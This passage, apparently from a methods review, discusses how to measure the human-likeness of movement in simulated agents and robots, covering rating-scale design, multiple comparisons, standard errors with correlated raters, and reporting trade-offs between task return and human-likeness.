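Boban and Sužnjević, in *Beyond the Ragdoll* (2025), asked several questions about each movement instead of one. They trained a simulated body to fall safely after a push from the front. The reward penalised hard blows to the head, large forces on the body and strong motor commands, and it used no human data. They compared this task-only agent with recordings of a person falling, which a program picked based on the strength of the push. They showed both sets of movements on the same plain figure.

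Twenty-five people pushed each figure as often as they liked, then rated it on eight five-point scales:

| Question | Higher rating |
|---|---|
| Mechanical or organic? | Motion capture |
| Humanlike? | Motion capture |
| Clumsy or graceful? | Motion capture |
| Surprising or expected? | Motion capture |
| Would a person be likely to fall like this? | Motion capture |
| Does the movement seem to follow the laws of physics? | Motion capture |
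| Unchanging or reactive? | Learned control |
| Does the character look injured? | No significant difference |

Twenty-two people preferred motion capture overall, one preferred the learned control and two had no preference. Asking only for an overall preference would have missed the learned control's one advantage, which could matter in a game where players push characters around.

Asking more questions also raises the chance of a false finding. If there were no real differences and the eight answers were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. Boban and Sužnjević corrected for this, and the seven differences remained significant.

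The labels at the ends of a scale also affect what it measures. Kenan, Bremner and Giuliani (2026), in *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, asked 21 people to watch a simulated robot arm write letters and to rate each one between "original font" and "human writing". The average was 71.5 out of 100. A font defines the shape of a letter more than the movement of an arm, and raters said that speed had influenced them least. The score therefore mainly shows that the letters looked more handwritten than printed. Kenan and colleagues didn't include a robot that traced the font, so there is no baseline to compare the score with.

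### Movements that look more human than human ones

Even a carefully worded question measures how human a movement looks to raters, which can differ from how closely it resembles real human movement. For *Assessment of human-likeness and naturalness of interceptive arm reaching movement* (2014), Chiovetto, Mukovskiy and colleagues trained three control methods on recordings of people reaching. The task was a double-step reach, in which the target typically jumps after the hand has started moving. They showed the generated movements on a robot-shaped figure, along with the original human movements retargeted to the same figure.

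The raters gave the highest scores for both "human-likeness" and "naturalness" to the smoothest movements, not to the human ones. Chiovetto and colleagues suggest that people may judge simple properties of a movement instead of the details of how people move. Retargeting could also have made the human movements look worse, and a real mid-reach correction may look like a fault to someone who doesn't know the target moved. The conference abstract doesn't give the number of raters or their scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

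The falling study contains a similar mismatch. Raters thought the recorded fall followed the laws of physics better than the learned one, even though the learned fall came from a physics simulator and the program only played back the recorded one. Several raters also complained that the recorded person seemed to be overacting or faking the push.

Distances from human movement data and human ratings can rank the same agents in opposite orders without either being wrong. If raters give higher scores to extra smoothness, a judge trained on their ratings will too, and an agent trained on that judge may end up moving more smoothly than people do. Such an agent would suit an animated film but not a study of how people move.

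### Whether people can predict the movement

For robots that work near people, as for cars, being easy to anticipate may matter more than looking human. In *Humanoid Factors*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) argue that designers should make robots "human compatible" rather than human-like. A person nearby should be able to tell from a robot's movement what it is about to do and when.

To test this, Liu and colleagues suggest pausing an interaction and asking people what the robot will do next. They also recommend recording whether people hesitate, keep away from the robot or repeatedly check on it, because people may say they trust it but act as if they don't.

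Their own experiment tested timing. When people reach for a small target, the time they take follows a pattern known as Fitts' law:

time = a + b × log₂(2 × distance / target width)

Here a and b are constants estimated from the data. Doubling the distance or halving the width adds the same amount of time. The two reaches in the worked example don't follow this law, because their durations depend on the distance and the acceleration limit but not on the size of the target.

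An operator guided the arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to a 2-centimetre target 99 times, from distances of 20 to 50 centimetres. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to copy these movements. Fitts' law accounted for 74 percent of the variation in the operator's times and 60 percent of the variation in the policy's times in simulation. The pattern did not hold on the real robot, where the arm often reached the target but circled around it instead of stopping. A test that only checked whether the arm reached the target would have missed this.

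Liu and colleagues present this as an illustration, with one robot, one operator and one task. The robot also ran without sensor feedback, so the policy and the hardware could both have contributed to the failure. The experiment measured whether the timing was human-like and included no prediction task. The result supports a claim about predictability only if people find human timing easiest to predict, which is plausible but needs its own test.

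### A score for a robot's body and controller

Two studies can both report "human-likeness" and measure unrelated things. *BRIDGE* (2026) presents a humanoid robot 88 centimetres tall and a "human-likeness score" for comparing it with other robots. The score combines two errors:

score = exp(−(0.5 × retargeting error + 0.5 × tracking error) / 0.05)

The retargeting error is the difference between recorded human movements and the closest versions that the robot's body allows. The tracking error is the difference between those versions and the robot's movements in simulation when a trained controller is used to follow them.

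| Robot | Retargeting error | Tracking error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.53 |
| Bumi | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.43 |
| K1 | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.42 |
| ToddlerBot | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.39 |

Testing how closely robots can follow recordings of human movement is a reasonable way to find which robot best reproduces it. The test doesn't measure how a robot moves when it has a task and no recording to follow. The robot body with the top score could still learn to roll up a staircase if it were rewarded for speed.

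The size of the score has no meaning by itself. If the designers had divided by 0.5 instead of 0.05, Bridge would score 0.94 and ToddlerBot 0.91, with the same errors and ranking. The designers also chose Bridge's proportions to minimise the retargeting error and used tracking performance to select its waist joint and motors. Bridge's lead shows that this process worked, but a measure that played no part in the design would be a more independent test. *BRIDGE*'s "subjective" comparison describes pictures of the robots in several poses but reports no ratings.

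### What 76 answers can show

Rating studies are often small. Guo and colleagues collected 76 answers per agent, four from each of 19 raters. The raters mistook MAQ+RLPD for the human in 39 percent of pairs and plain RLPD in 24 percent.

If the answers are independent, the standard error of a percentage, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed share and n is the number of answers. For MAQ+RLPD this is √(0.39 × 0.61 / 76), or 5.6 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 28 to 50 percent. The result is therefore compatible with an agent that fools raters little more than a quarter of the time, and almost compatible with one that they can't tell from a person.

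For plain RLPD, the standard error is 4.9 points. The standard error of the difference between the agents is √(5.6² + 4.9²), or 7.4 points. The 15-point lead is about two standard errors, so the true lead could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 30 points.

The evidence that MAQ helps in general is stronger. Across the three learning methods, agents with MAQ fooled raters 35 percent of the time on average, compared with 19 percent for agents without it. With 228 answers for each group, that difference is about four standard errors.

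### Repeated answers from one rater

These calculations treat the 76 answers as if they came from 76 people. One rater may know what to look for and spot the agent on all four tasks, while another guesses every time. A second answer from the same person then adds less information than an answer from someone new.

If each rater gives m answers and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the answers are worth

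n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With four answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the 76 answers are worth about 48, and the interval for MAQ+RLPD widens to 25–53 percent. If every rater gave the same answer on all four tasks, the 76 answers would be worth only 19. Guo and colleagues don't report the correlation, so 0.2 is only an illustration.

The same correlation would reduce the lead over plain RLPD from two standard errors to about 1.6. However, the same 19 people judged both agents. If some people are easy to fool whichever agent they see, this affects both percentages and partly cancels out in the difference. The right analysis is to calculate the difference for each rater and measure how much it varies among the 19. A simple way is to draw 19 raters at random, allowing repeats, keep each person's answers together and recalculate the lead. The middle 95 percent of the results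 from several thousand such draws gives an approximate interval.

In the handwriting study, 21 raters gave 1,092 ratings, with an average of 71.5 and a standard deviation of 22.6. If all the ratings were independent, the margin of error for the average would be about 1.3 points. But individual raters' averages ranged from 50 to 96. If those averages follow a bell curve, a range that wide among 21 people implies a standard deviation of about 12, which raises the margin of error to about 5.5 points. Differences between raters probably affect scales more than two-way choices, because some people give high scores to everything.

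A margin of error of 5 points around 50 percent requires about 384 independent answers. If each rater gives four answers, and answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.2, the study needs about 154 raters. An agent is "indistinguishable from a human" only if the whole confidence interval lies within limits set in advance, such as 45 to 55 percent. Including 50 percent is not enough, because a study with very few raters produces a wide interval that can easily include it.

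### Clips and training runs also vary

Adding raters does not reduce the error that comes from showing them only a few pairs of clips. Suppose an agent's share of the votes varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With ten pairs, this variation alone gives a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, however many raters vote. With 40 pairs, the standard error falls to 2.4 points. The preference for Puppeteer over TD-MPC2 rested on ten pairs, but it was lopsided enough that an error of this size would not overturn it, though it might overturn a closer result.

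Training runs also vary. In the robot-hand experiments, MAQ+SAC opened the door 56 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 50 points over three runs. This is possible only if one run almost never opened the door and the other two each succeeded at least about two thirds of the time, so no single clip could represent that agent.

With three runs, a 95 percent interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. Luqman and colleagues report the spread for each task, so readers can check their comparisons. Averaged over the four tasks, HiMAQ+RLPD scored 0.62 for state similarity and MAQ+RLPD scored 0.56. The standard error of that difference is about 0.05, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With IQL, success rose from 39 to 68 percent, a difference of more than ten standard errors. The new codebook clearly improved success with IQL, but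 the evidence that it made movement more human-like is weak.

### A procedure for reporting results

The following steps would avoid most of these problems:

1. Report return, task success and human-likeness for the same policies in one table. The robot hand's door task showed how misleading the return can be on its own. Give the reward formula, time limit and rules for ending an episode as well.
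2. Train each agent at least five times, and preferably ten, with different random seeds. Show every run or its spread, and include clips from several runs in the rating study.
3. Choose clips at random before anyone has watched or scored them, not from each agent's best attempts as Luqman and colleagues did. If failures are common, collect separate ratings for successful attempts, so that raters don't confuse clumsiness with failure.
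4. Include human clips, shown on the same body and from the same camera position. On a rating scale, they show what score a real person gets. In a paired comparison, agents should face the human clips directly. A few pairs of two human clips also help, because any strong preference there reflects something other than humanness.
5. Publish the exact question, the possible answers and each rater's individual responses. Decide the main comparison and the number of raters before collecting answers.
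6. Vary the strength of the motion prior and plot return against human-likeness.

Plotting return against human-likeness is the closest an experiment can come to measuring the reward gap. In a method that adds a style reward, the designer trains agents with a range of weights on that reward, starting from zero, and plots each run as a dot, with human-likeness on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis. For any required level of human-likeness, the highest dot at or to the right of that level shows the best return found so far. The estimated gap is the difference between that return and the highest return on the whole plot. As with any comparison of trained agents, this estimate can be too high or too low. The designer should test the chosen policies again in new episodes, because the highest of many noisy results is usually partly luck.

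A second plot, with task success on the vertical axis, shows whether task success falls along with return.

Some methods have no weight to vary, but the designer can change another setting. When Luqman and colleagues increased HiMAQ+IQL's fine codebook from 32 entries to 48 and then 64, average success rose from 48 to 55 to 68 percent. State similarity was 0.62, 0.60 and 0.67. The largest codebook did best on both measures, so these results show no trade-off between success and human-likeness.

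Changing the weight can also miss good compromises. Suppose three policies are available:

| Policy | Return | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and strange | 10 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 | 0.5 |
| Slow and human-like | 0 | 1 |

Maximising return + w × human-likeness selects the compromise over the fast policy only if w is above 12, and over the slow policy only if w is below 8. No weight satisfies both, so the plot would jump from the fast policy to the slow one. Setting a minimum return of 4 and then maximising human-likeness would select the compromise. A large gap in the plot is therefore a reason to try fixed minimums before concluding that no policy lies in between.
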